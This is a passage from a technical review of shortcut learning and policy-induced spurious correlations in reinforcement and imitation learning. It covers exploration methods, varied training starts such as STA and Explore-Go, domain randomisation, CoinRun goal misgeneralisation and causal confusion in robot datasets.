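$$r_I(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k\text{-NN}} \rVert_2,$$

where $s_t^{k\text{-NN}}$ is the $k$th most similar earlier state in the same episode. The reward is high when the current screen looks unlike anything the agent has seen since the episode began, and like E3B it does not fade over training.

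Zisselman and colleagues found that exploring is harder to memorise than collecting rewards. After training on 200 levels of *Maze*, the exploration policy scored 1.7% worse on new levels, while an agent trained on the game's reward scored 38.8% worse. The corresponding gaps were 8.5% and 27.5% in *Jumper*, and 4.3% and 13.1% in *Miner*. In *Maze* and *Heist*, two of the games in which EDE did badly, ExpGen solved 83% and 74% of new levels. The best previous method had solved 66% in *Maze*.

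The paper also explains why removing misleading visual detail cannot solve every case. The researchers hid the walls and the goal in *Maze*, which left only information relevant to the task, and trained an agent with memory on 128 levels. The agent still memorised the training levels. It solved 85% of them, presumably by working out from its movements which maze it was in, but did no better than chance on new ones.

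ExpGen does not change the reward-seeking agents and uses disagreement between them to detect errors. This is reasonable on an unfamiliar level, where different agents are likely to guess differently. But in the T-Maze, separately trained agents may all find the same two routes and learn the same spurious correlation. They would then agree on the wrong goal after slipping on the ice, and the exploration policy would never take over. Exploring at test time is also risky when a single mistake ends the episode.

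### Exploration aimed at false causes

A more direct approach is to seek out experiences that could disprove a suspected correlation. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) describes a reward that encourages an agent to intervene in its environment to find errors in a causal model. In the T-Maze, a model might predict that the upper path leads to the green reward. The useful intervention would be to take the upper path after a purple signal, even though the agent is already familiar with the path and the signal separately.

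*Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* (Lyle, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to shortcuts. "Causal confusion" means mistaking a correlation for a cause, and earlier work had studied it mainly in imitation learning and in settings with hidden variables. Lyle and colleagues showed that it also occurs when an agent collects its own data. With too little exploration, it affected even algorithms with PAC-MDP guarantees, which limit the number of steps on which an agent acts much worse than optimally. These guarantees cover only the agent's return, and an agent can earn the maximum return even if it has learned the wrong causes. Their exploration strategy tests causal hypotheses by interacting with the environment, and it avoided confusion better than existing methods in a range of tasks. Of the exploration methods, it addresses the problem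 closest to policy confounding, but it was not tested on the 2024 gridworld tasks, which came later.

In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) appear to take the opposite view. According to a later paper, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, the key condition is that the learner must observe everything the data-collecting policy used to choose its actions. An agent learning from its own behaviour normally meets this condition.

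The two positions are compatible. A T-Maze agent that keeps its whole history has access to both the signal and its location. The link between goal and reward is causal given both. The confounding appears once the network drops the signal and conditions on location alone. Observing everything also doesn't help with combinations the agent never tries.

The same distinction limits a more recent proposal. *Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a "causal entropy" reward,

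$$\mathcal{H}(a \mid \operatorname{do}(s)) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[-\log \pi(a \mid \operatorname{do}(s))\big],$$

which encourages randomness in a policy defined by intervening on the state. It is meant for tasks with confounders, and without them it reduces to ordinary entropy. In the gridworlds, the agent's history contains every relevant variable, so causal entropy would probably offer no more protection than the ordinary kind.

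## Does it help to start training episodes from varied states?

A designer can start some training episodes in unusual states instead of waiting for the agent to reach them. In the version of Key2Door where the agent can see whether it has the key, some episodes could begin in cell 6 without the key. An agent that relies on its location would earn nothing in those episodes. The designer can provide this experience, which random actions rarely produce, as often as needed.

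When an episode starts in an unusual state, the agent acts and learns as it normally would. This gives it better data than a brief exploratory visit, because an exploring agent may leave the state by another exploratory action and never find out what its own policy would have achieved from there.

Varied starts also keep the best action in each state the same and change only how much training each state receives. Exploration bonuses and random overrides, by contrast, can change which policy is best.

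In an early test of the idea, *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained variants of DQN on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns points for crossing each line segment of a grid for the first time while avoiding five enemies. The standard agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude when one segment was already filled in at the start. An agent that began every training episode with 50 random actions did better than the standard agent in every test, and earned almost twice as much when taking over from a human player.

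One of these tests moved a single enemy up to 20 steps along its path. The enemies follow a fixed timetable, so an agent with a settled routine always meets them in the same places. This correlation between its position and theirs is policy-induced. Starting episodes with fifty random actions varies where the agent meets the enemies, which may explain why the agent trained this way did nearly as well with the moved enemy as one trained entirely in that condition.

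*Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018) proposed restarting episodes from a memory of the agent's own past states. This improved training in all four environments tested, with the largest gains where rewards were hard to find. The method was meant to improve exploration, though, and the experiments did not test generalisation.

### Borrowing other agents' states

Relay evaluation uses other trained agents as a source of unusual states, and these states can also be used to start training episodes. Lan and colleagues trained several helper agents with SAC and collected the states from the best 75% of their runs. They then trained a new SAC agent that began about 90% of its episodes from one of these states. They did not put the helpers' transitions directly into the replay buffer, because most algorithms learn poorly from actions unlike their own.

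With only one helper, the new Humanoid agent's failure rate when started from other SAC agents' states rose from 38.0% to 55.7%, perhaps because it had overfitted to its helper's way of running. With eight helpers the rate fell to 11.4%, and 16 brought no further improvement. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, even one helper reduced the failure rate from 32.6% to 19.8%.

The length of the borrowed episodes also affected the failure rate. With 16 helpers on Humanoid, the failure rate was 30.4% when these episodes were capped at 50 steps and 13.2% when they were capped at 100. Raising the cap to 200 or 500 steps gave no further benefit. The main drawback is that the whole procedure with 16 helpers takes 17 times the resources needed to train one agent.

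### Self-Trajectory Augmentation

Lan and colleagues' main proposal, Self-Trajectory Augmentation (STA), does without helpers by using the agent's own past. The states an agent visits change as it learns, so its current policy may no longer know how to handle some of its old ones. STA works as follows:

1. About one episode in ten starts normally and can last the full 1,000 steps.
2. For the other episodes, the algorithm samples five candidates from a store of past states. It picks the one with the lowest predicted value, $Q(s, \pi(s))$, and the agent acts from there for at most 100 steps.
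3. All the new transitions go into the replay buffer, and SAC trains on them as usual.
4. The algorithm scores each new state by the rewards that followed it,
$$\text{score}(s_t) = \sum_{i=t}^{t+49} r_i,$$
and stores the state if its score is in the top 75% for the latest stretch of training.

The score is meant to exclude hopeless states, such as a robot that is already falling. The pass mark rises as the agent improves, so the sampling step also skips old states whose scores are too far below the highest mark so far. Among the remaining states, a low predicted value is meant to identify those the agent used to handle well but is now unsure about.

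The table shows failure rates on Humanoid. SA-PPO is one of the noise-tolerant PPO variants from the relay tests, and its agents' states were the hardest for SAC to take over from.

| Training method | From SAC agents' states | From SA-PPO agents' states |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| 1 helper | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 helpers | 41.5% | 78.8% |
| 4 helpers | 24.0% | 71.9% |
| 8 helpers | 11.4% | 59.9% |
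| 16 helpers | 13.2% | 58.1% |
| STA, random choice of state | 19.7% | 64.2% |
| STA, lower value of 2 | 8.5% | 48.5% |
| STA, lowest value of 5 | 5.77% | 25.2% |

STA used the same three million environment steps as ordinary SAC and took almost the same time to train. It did not reduce performance from normal starting positions, where average return on Humanoid rose from 5,650 to 5,899 and the failure rate on Hopper fell from 5.75% to 0.42%.

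An unlimited replay buffer also reuses the agent's own history, but it barely helped on Humanoid. Even restarting from randomly chosen past states worked much better, so acting from old states with the current policy seems to help far more than training on what an earlier policy did there.

STA was not the best method on Hopper, where its failure rate from SAC agents' states was 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for 16 helpers. Lan and colleagues suggest that a one-legged robot has so few ways to hop that 16 helpers cover most of them. The predicted values also do a poor job of separating failures from successes on Hopper, averaging 337 on states where SAC agents failed and 355 where they succeeded.

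Lan and colleagues chose different cut-offs for old states in different tasks by comparing the options on the relay test itself, which may make the results look slightly better than they are. The choice doesn't affect the main conclusion, because across the four cut-offs they tried on Humanoid, the failure rate from SAC agents' states ranged from 4.4% to 9.1%, far below 38.0%.

### Would STA find a shortcut?

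The relay results directly measure out-of-trajectory generalisation. But the original failures may have come from unfamiliar postures rather than shortcuts, in which case STA may have helped only by making those postures familiar.

STA's way of choosing starting states could even work against it in a T-Maze. Suppose the network no longer uses the signal, and the store contains a state on the upper path after a purple signal. The network predicts a high value for that state, as if the agent will reach the correct goal, so STA will tend to choose other states. If the agent starts there anyway, it goes to the wrong goal and earns a low score, so the states from that run probably won't enter the store. Choosing states at random, with no score requirement, might therefore correct this kind of shortcut better, but Lan and colleagues tested only robot control.

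The Amidar experiments are another reason to be cautious about predicted values. Witty and colleagues found that their standard agent always overestimated the value of states off its usual path. The SAC agents on Humanoid predicted lower values for states reached by other agents, so whether a problem shows up as a low prediction depends on the agent and the task.

### Reachable and unreachable contexts

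Many tests of varied starts use new levels instead of forced deviations. To interpret them, it helps to know whether the agent could have met the test states in training. The features of a task that stay fixed for one episode, such as the layout or the goal, are its context. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state reachable if some sequence of actions could lead to it from a training start. Write $S_r$ for the set of all such states. A test context with starting state $s_0$ is then

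- reachable if $s_0 \in S_r$, for example when the agent starts elsewhere in a maze it trained on
- unreachable if $s_0 \notin S_r$, for example when the walls are in new places and the agent can't move them.

An agent that starts in $S_r$ can't leave it, because any state it can get to from a reachable state is also reachable. A policy that is optimal throughout $S_r$ is therefore optimal in every reachable context. An agent could learn such a policy even with a lookup table, given enough experience. The policy may not be optimal in an unreachable context, since every state there may be new.

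Weltevrede and colleagues tested both kinds in Four Rooms, a small grid of four rooms joined by narrow doorways. They trained DQN agents from 40 starting states, with 100 random seeds and a replay buffer that kept everything. Spreading exploration over 500,000 steps instead of 50,000 barely affected training return, but the agents learned the best action in a larger share of the reachable states. They also did better from new positions in the training layouts and in layouts they had never seen. The new positions are close to a forced deviation, because the doorways and the goal stayed the same. This is evidence for varied data in general, since the experiment changed how long the agents explored, not where their episodes began.

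Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) say in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* that it is unclear how out-of-trajectory generalisation relates to their distinction between reachable and unreachable states. In most cases a forced deviation leads to a reachable state, such as cell 6 without the key in the 2025 version of Key2Door. The 2024 version is an exception because its test begins with a history that can't occur in training and is therefore unreachable by this definition.

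### Explore-Go

STA has to place the agent directly in a stored state. Explore-Go lets the agent get to its unusual starting state by itself. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, introduced the method, and the other 2024 paper, revised in 2026, develops it further. At the start of each training episode:

1. The algorithm draws a number $k$ at random between 0 and a maximum $K$.
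2. A separate exploration policy, which ignores the task's rewards, controls the agent for $k$ steps.
3. The main agent takes over, treats the current state as the start of the episode, and learns as usual.

The main agent never trains on the data from step 2, so the method is suitable for PPO, which needs data from its own current policy. The only change to PPO's task is that episodes start from more states. The discarded data can still train the exploration policy. At test time there is no exploration phase.

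If the agent has a memory, Explore-Go clears it when the main agent takes over. This would be a problem in the Frozen T-Maze, because an agent that took over partway along a path would have no record of the signal. Keeping the memory would give the agent useful combinations, such as a purple signal with the upper path.

### The cross-shaped example

Weltevrede and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a cross-shaped grid. The agent starts at the end of one of the four arms and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training contexts has its own starting arm and background colour. In the blue context, the agent starts at the top, so its best action is to go down until it reaches the centre.

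An agent that always takes the shortest route sees blue only while going down, and it sees each of the other colours only while taking one other action. It can therefore choose its action based on the background colour and ignore its position. The grid is five cells wide, so each arm has two cells and the four shortest routes cover only eight combinations of colour and position.

The agent can also step directly from the end of one arm to the end of the next. If it moves right from the top of the blue cross, it lands at the end of the right-hand arm, where the best action is left. Over all 32 reachable combinations, every colour occurs with every best action, and colour does not predict the best action. The correlation exists only because the agent keeps to the shortest routes, so it is policy-induced.

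In the experiment, PPO learned all four training contexts but did not reliably reach the centre against a white background, even with an entropy bonus (coefficient 0.01). PPO with Explore-Go, which took up to eight random steps at the start of each episode, learned more slowly but reached a similar training score and did much better against the white background, averaged over 100 seeds.

White backgrounds never occur in training, so this test measures generalisation to an unreachable context. Starting the trained agent on the right-hand arm of the blue cross would check for the shortcut more directly, because an agent that relied on colour would try to go down. The white test is informative mainly because the example is so simple that colour is almost the only thing the agent could have misused.

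### Coverage and value error

Weltevrede and colleagues compare the extra starts to data augmentation, in which a designer adds altered copies of training images so that a network learns to ignore irrelevant details. The blue, green and red versions of "go down" are like recoloured copies of one picture. This could explain why seeing more of the training contexts also helps in unreachable ones. If so, exploring more should help too, but the extra data is less useful when its targets are wrong.

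DQN can produce such targets when it learns from exploratory steps. Suppose an exploring agent moves from state $s$ to $s'$ and then turns back, although its own policy would have gone forward. The target for the first step depends on the estimated value of the action that looks best in $s'$, which may be going forward, an action the agent has never tried there. If that estimate is too high, the error passes back to $s$ and may spread further. When the agent starts in $s'$ and follows its own policy, it goes forward and can correct the estimate.

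Wrong targets may also create new spurious correlations, because the network can only fit them through some accidental pattern, such as a particular colour in a particular position. But wrong targets aren't always harmful overall. In the cross-shaped grid, even a wrong action on the right-hand arm of the blue cross could break the link between blue and "down". In Four Rooms, adding some random transitions to DQN's buffer raised the average value error but slightly improved scores in unseen contexts.

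The main Four Rooms experiment compared several ways of exploring. The agents trained on 200 contexts and were tested on 200 unreachable ones with new doorway positions. Each result is an average over 20 seeds. Adding Explore-Go improved test scores for both DQN and PPO, although it lowered PPO's training scores.

The researchers then compared Explore-Go with temporally equalised exploration (TEE), the part of EDE that runs many copies of the agent with different exploration coefficients throughout training. TEE covered more of the reachable states and actions than Explore-Go but generalised worse. Because the grid is small, the researchers could compute the true optimal value of every reachable state, and TEE's value error was clearly higher than Explore-Go's. Raising the exploration coefficient of ordinary DQN from 0.01 to 0.5 made the agent explore more and its buffer more varied, but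 its values were no more accurate, and it also generalised worse than Explore-Go.

These comparisons change several things at once, including which states fill the buffer. Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect. When the researchers kept Explore-Go but added the normally discarded data to the buffer, value error rose and test scores fell. However, this exploratory data also took up space that the agent's own experience would otherwise have filled. Weltevrede and colleagues accept that their results don't fully isolate or prove the trade-off between coverage and value error, but the results do show that higher coverage alone is a poor predictor of how well an agent will generalise.

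### Results in larger environments

Explore-Go also worked in a first-person maze from ViZDoom, a research platform based on the game *Doom*. The agent must find a green vest and sees only what is in front of it. The vest had four possible positions in training and 14 in the test. Over 20 seeds, a version of PPO with memory did about equally well in training with and without Explore-Go, but did significantly better in the test with it. Clearing the memory does no harm here, because the agent can search for the vest from wherever it is.

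Other results are weaker. In two simulated control tasks, Explore-Go gave SAC only a slight advantage, possibly due to chance, when the agent received the state directly. When the agent received images instead, the improvement was clear in one task. In the June 2024 experiments on Procgen's 16 games, with five seeds per game, Explore-Go made no significant difference on 11 games. It looked slightly worse than PPO on two and possibly better on three (*Bigfish*, *Plunder* and *StarPilot*).

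In those three games, other objects move by themselves, so the situation changes even if the player hardly moves. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploration policy was too weak to reach new states in the other games. This is plausible, because Explore-Go can only start training from states that its exploration policy reaches.

STA's relay results directly measure recovery after a deviation, but they come from tasks in which nobody has identified a shortcut. Explore-Go has a clear example of a policy-induced correlation, but its reported results cover new contexts rather than recovery. Placing Explore-Go agents off their usual routes in the training layouts of Four Rooms would help to show whether agents recover when a shortcut is known to exist, as would running STA in Key2Door with the test start kept out of its store.

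### Which starting states to use

Research on robot manipulation has since used varied starts on a much larger scale. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) introduced OmniReset, which uses PPO to train an agent in simulation on tasks such as screwing a leg into a table. A program generates starting states in which the gripper is away from the object, close to it, holding it in mid-air, or touching it near the goal. The program doesn't specify how the agent should get from one kind of state to another.

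The resulting agents succeeded in about 90–95% of simulated trials on three tasks. Yin and colleagues also took starting states from successful demonstrations and disturbed them with forces of increasing strength. OmniReset's success rate hardly changed, while the competing methods' rates dropped quickly even under small forces. One competing method also used PPO with varied starting states, but drew them only from 100 demonstrations, and it succeeded from a much narrower range of positions.

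The disturbed starts are close to forced deviations, since the task stays the same. But OmniReset had trained on a much wider range of starts than its competitors, so the disturbed starts were probably less unusual for it. The experiment shows that broad coverage helps, but it doesn't test for policy-induced correlations.

More variety is not always better, as the single helper on Humanoid suggests. *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026) compared starting states for robots that have to perform several skills in sequence. States taken from successful demonstrations led to 69 successes in 380 attempts, compared with 16 in 380 for random changes to the starting state. Random changes can produce situations that never arise in practice, or break physical relationships that the task depends on. Removing a false correlation requires states that are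 unusual for the agent but still possible in its environment.

### Costs

STA and OmniReset both need a simulator that can put the robot into any chosen state. An engineer can't easily place a real humanoid in mid-stride with the right speed in every joint. Even in simulation, some states are physically impossible, so OmniReset generates its starting states in advance and discards those in which objects overlap or fail to settle.

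Training from varied starts on a large scale also takes a lot of computing power. With too few parallel simulations, OmniReset agents learned to finish the leg-screwing task from states near the goal but struggled to complete it from the beginning. Yin and colleagues suggest that large batches keep the agent from forgetting what it has learned while many of its starts still end in failure. Performance also dropped on a real robot, where new policies trained to imitate the simulated agents from camera images had success rates of 85% for inserting a peg, 56% for the table leg and 15% for a drawer.

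Explore-Go doesn't need to place the agent in a chosen state, so it could in principle run on a physical system, with the usual dangers of exploring there. However, it uses some environment steps for exploration. In Four Rooms with $K = 50$, exploration takes an average of about 25 steps per episode, out of a maximum of 100. In the cross-shaped grid the average is about four, twice the length of the shortest route. Weltevrede and colleagues counted these steps when comparing methods, so the improvements in Four Rooms and ViZDoom came despite less training data for the main agent. They also found that a wide range of $K$ values gives similar results. If $K$ is too small, the starts are hardly more varied than before, and if it is too large, little of each episode is left for learning the task.

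## Do randomised environments and deliberately varied datasets help?

Designers can vary an environment's appearance, physics or layout, as well as the behaviour of the agent that collects the data. Any of these changes can remove a shortcut, but only if it breaks the correlation the shortcut relies on.

Suppose the walls of the T-Maze take a random colour in every episode. The network learns to ignore wall colour because it doesn't predict anything. But the agent still goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, so being on the upper path still implies a green signal, and relying on location yields as much reward as before.

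Slippery floors can break the link. Suppose that the agent slides onto the other path with probability $p$ soon after leaving the start. If the two signals are equally common, then

$$P(\text{green} \mid \text{upper path}) = 1 - p.$$

An agent that relies on location now reaches the wrong goal in a share $p$ of its episodes, so its average reward at the goal falls from 1 to $1-2p$. When $p = 0.1$, its average is 0.8, while an agent that remembers the signal still gets 1. Training therefore favours remembering the signal, much as it does when random actions push the agent across.

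Other changes to the physics would not help in the T-Maze. A floor that slows the agent down breaks the correlation with the clock in "Watch the Time", but a slower T-Maze agent still takes its usual path. Layout changes also help only if they alter which path the agent takes. A wall that sometimes blocks the upper path forces the agent onto the lower one after green, but a longer corridor does not affect its choice.

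The most direct option is to vary the agent's behaviour. If a coin toss decides which path the agent takes, and the agent crosses over later when necessary, its location no longer predicts the signal.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation randomly varies a simulator's appearance or physics during training. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to work from 1997 and 2017 and describes it as uniform sampling from ranges set by hand. Later methods trained a second program to generate levels on which the agent does badly. According to *DRED*, well-tuned plain domain randomisation still does much better than these adversarial generators.

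Most of the evidence for such methods comes from tests on new environments. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, exclude generalisation to new states within one environment, which is where out-of-trajectory failures occur. They also point out that in Procgen a single random seed determines the whole level, so when an agent fails on a new level, it is hard to say which feature was responsible. In the Distracting Control Suite, the experimenter can set particular distractions, such as object colours or the camera angle. They recommend combining generated levels with factors that the experimenter controls.

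### How often does the coin have to move?

The best-known measurement of how much variation is enough comes from CoinRun, although its designers deliberately introduced the correlation. In the original game, from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the goals "go right" and "get the coin" lead to the same behaviour in every level.

Adding more levels of this kind does not separate the two rules. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin. The agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small advantage may only reflect better skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since the agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

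Langosco and colleagues (2022) varied the share of training levels in which the coin was in a random place. Moving it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the agents' tendency to run past it, and moving it more often helped further. The researchers counted running past the coin separately from dying or getting stuck, so the improvement reflects a change in what the agents pursued, not just better play. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could still find coins anywhere in it.

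The problem was harder to fix in the maze variant. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged the region in steps from size 1 to 16. Agents did better on fully random placements as the region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This is probably because heading for the corner still brings the agent close to the cheese when the region is small, so the mistake does little harm.

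Varying one feature of the environment also doesn't make up for keeping another fixed. In a third game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. They trained in many mazes, but always with twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues tested them with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were worthless.

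The 2% figure should not be applied to policy-induced correlations. CoinRun's designers decide where the coin is, so moving it in 2% of levels produces counterexamples in about 2% of episodes, however skilled the agent becomes. But in the T-Maze, the agent decides which path goes with which signal. If a designer added a passage between the two paths to every level, an agent that had settled on its routes would never use it. A change guarantees a share of counterexamples only if it forces the agent to cross from one path to the other.

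### Letting prediction errors choose the levels

Instead of sampling levels uniformly, a training program can choose the ones that seem most useful. Prioritised level replay, introduced in 2021, repeats levels on which the agent's value predictions are least accurate. Garcin and colleagues offered an explanation in 2024 for why this improves scores on new levels. An agent that can recognise each training level can learn a separate policy for each, and those policies are of little use elsewhere. They build on an earlier bound,

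$$\text{gap} \leq \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(L;\pi)},$$

where the gap is the average return on training levels minus that on test levels, $|L|$ is the number of training levels and $D$ limits the size of the returns. $I(L;\pi)$ is the mutual information between level and policy, which measures how much the agent's choice of actions reveals about which level it is in.

Garcin and colleagues found that PPO agents trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game learned to recognise those levels. A simple classifier could identify the level from the agent's internal representation 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. Choosing training levels with high value error reduced this to 35%, because an agent that has memorised a level predicts its returns well, so that level is no longer chosen.

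Choosing levels directly for being hard to identify reduced the figure to 19% and gave the smallest gap between training and test scores. But the small gap was not much use, because the agents learned less overall and had the worst test scores.

DRED adds generated levels to the chosen ones. Garcin and colleagues tested it in a gridworld where the agent sees only the adjacent tiles and must search for a goal. Green "moss" tiles are more common near the goal and orange "lava" tiles are less common there, so a good policy follows the moss. They trained a generative network on 512 starting levels to produce similar ones. The agents earned 1.2 times the return of the next best method on new levels, and two to three times as much on harder ones.

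Domain randomisation did badly in this test, even on the 512 starting levels, and so did other generators that didn't use those levels. The correlation between moss and the goal holds in every level the designers care about, so the agent should use it. But random layouts may not put moss near the goal, so an agent trained on them has little reason to follow it. Indiscriminate randomisation can therefore remove useful correlations like this one along with spurious ones.

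All of these results are for new levels. In the T-Maze, value errors alone would probably not reveal the shortcut, because an agent's predictions are accurate as long as it stays on its usual path. If some levels had slippery floors, an agent relying on location would predict +1 on those levels and sometimes get −1. The program would then choose them more often. Adaptive selection can make good use of rare counterexamples, but only if the pool already contains them.

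### A demonstrator's habits

An agent that learns from recordings cannot vary its own experience, and the correlations in its data come from the behaviour of whoever made them. Suau distinguishes this from policy confounding because the learner does not create the correlation. The mechanism is otherwise similar, since in both cases a policy links variables that are independent in the environment.

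The simplest way to learn from recordings is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action from the expert's observation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is on in nearly every frame where the driver is braking, so a network can predict braking from the light alone. On the road, that network never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking begins. A network trained without the dashboard in view has to base its braking on pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

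The expert's previous action causes the same problem, because people and robots tend to continue what they are doing. De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations in a simple car-on-a-hill task, a hopping robot and three Atari games. The cloned policies then needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score, or never reached it. In Pong, policies given the previous action predicted the expert's actions on unseen recordings better than policies without it, but scored lower when they played the game. Testing on more recordings from the same expert therefore cannot detect the problem, just as an ordinary test cannot detect the T-Maze shortcut.

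Realistic driving data show the same pattern. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, cited by De Haan and colleagues, a driving policy given the car's past positions predicted the expert's driving better than one without them. But in the simulator, it drove only a little over half as far and had almost twice as many collisions.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and addresses it without further access to the environment. Its method relies on knowing that the previous action is the misleading feature, and that knowledge is not always available. As of November 2026, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes causal confusion as unsolved. Each form has needed its own remedy or a resource-intensive general one, and no one has shown that a specific remedy for one form works for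 another. The paper also notes that the cause is disputed, with some researchers blaming feedback in which a policy's own errors lead it into states absent from the recordings. The two explanations are compatible, because a network that copies the previous action will also repeat its own errors.

### Randomising the demonstrator's choices

De Haan and colleagues addressed this by testing which inputs the expert actually used. They trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, which gives $2^n$ possible policies for $n$ inputs. They then looked for the best subset, either by running some of these policies and comparing their returns or by asking the expert what to do in states where the policies disagreed most. The second approach needed far fewer expert queries than DAgger, the standard method of asking an expert to label the states a learner reaches.

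Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead experiment on the starting state, which the designer can set, to work out which variables to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a variable the expert relies on. It needs neither a reward function nor further questions to the expert, but they demonstrated it only on two simple control tasks.

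Randomising while the recordings are being made can prevent the correlation from arising. Suppose a demonstrator in the T-Maze tosses a coin to choose a path and crosses over later if the path leads to the wrong goal. The toss is independent of the signal, so

$$P(\text{green} \mid \text{upper path}) = P(\text{green}) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The recordings now contain every combination of path and signal, and a network has to use the signal to imitate them. The demonstrator should randomise only between strategies that complete the task, because a clone also copies bad actions. The choice also has to be independent of everything else the network can see. For example, if someone demonstrates one strategy in the morning and another in the afternoon, daylight becomes a new cue.

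For a continuous task such as driving, the researcher can disturb the car at random and record the driver's correction. The correct action then depends less on the previous one. This may not be enough by itself, because Wang and colleagues' recordings included such disturbances and the policy with access to the past still drove worse than the one without it.

Sometimes the situation determines the strategy, so the demonstrator has no choice to randomise. The researcher can then randomise irrelevant conditions instead, such as the background or camera position.

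### Large robot datasets

The largest robot datasets combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied one such dataset, Open X-Embodiment, which has more than a million episodes. In a simulator, they instructed three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently picked up a can of Coke instead, a task from a different part of the dataset. The policies appear to have acted on the look of the scene rather than the instruction.

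Xing and colleagues model the problem with two sub-datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints. Let $u$ be the task and $v$ the camera viewpoint, and suppose that the two are independent within each sub-dataset. The strength of the link between them, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}, \qquad C = H(u_1) + H(u_2) + H(v_1) + H(v_2),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of variety in bits, and the subscripts stand for the two sub-datasets. With one task and one viewpoint in each, $C = 0$ and the link is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, $C = 8$ and the link falls to one third.

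This measure somewhat overstates the benefit of variety. In both cases the viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset with certainty and so rules out half the tasks. The score falls because more uncertainty about the task remains once the sub-dataset is known. The link itself cannot be removed unless the sub-datasets overlap.

An experiment with a real robot arm shows that a little overlap between datasets may be enough to reduce a spurious correlation. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, on two sets of recordings. Each set paired one viewpoint with one object and its instruction. When they swapped the pairings, the model succeeded only 20% of the time and often carried out the instruction paired with that viewpoint in training. They then added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints. The training data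 still lacked the swapped pairings, but the viewpoint alone no longer determined the task. Success rose to 75%, and the model stopped choosing tasks by viewpoint.

Generating artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint raised success to 55%. This approach is useful when collecting more recordings is impractical, although image generators can introduce errors.

More variety can also make generalisation worse. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own. A smaller model, MiniVLA, then failed every test that swapped the pairings between tasks and viewpoints, because each viewpoint identified a single task.

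These tests recombine familiar viewpoints and tasks, so unfamiliar scenery can't explain the failures. They still aren't forced deviations, because the robot can't change a fixed camera's viewpoint by moving its arm.

### Selecting from existing recordings

If a dataset already contains some counterexamples, a researcher can give them more weight or remove some of the misleading recordings. The difficulty is knowing which is which. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how each demonstration affects the trained policy's chance of success. They run the policy a number of times and give every demonstration $\xi$ the score

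$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is a test run of $H$ steps, and $R(\tau)$ is +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The inner term $\Psi_a$ estimates how much more likely the policy would be to take action $a'$ in state $s'$ if the demonstrated step $(s,a)$ had slightly more weight in training. A demonstration that made the actions in failed runs more likely therefore gets a low score. Agia and colleagues remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations and retrain the policy.

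Agia and colleagues included a known false cue in one of their tests. A robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. The two motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurred more often with a particular background colour. Against a white background, which usually appeared with the horizontal pull, the policy succeeded in 44% of 25 trials, often pulling horizontally and making the upper book fall. After CUPID removed demonstrations that combined the white background with a horizontal pull, the retrained policy succeeded in 84%.

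Simpler selection methods failed on this task. One compared the states in successful and failed runs and apparently treated the stacked book as the cause of failure, since it was present when the robot failed. Others favoured smooth, consistent demonstrations and kept too many horizontal pulls.

A second task, tucking a recycling bin under a shelf, could be done by sliding the bin or lifting it. Two thirds of the demonstrations used sliding, and the policy learned only that strategy. When Agia and colleagues secretly changed how the bin's weight was distributed, sliding became unreliable and the policy failed every time. CUPID raised success to between 84% and 88% by favouring demonstrations that used lifting, even though it had no successful runs to learn from.

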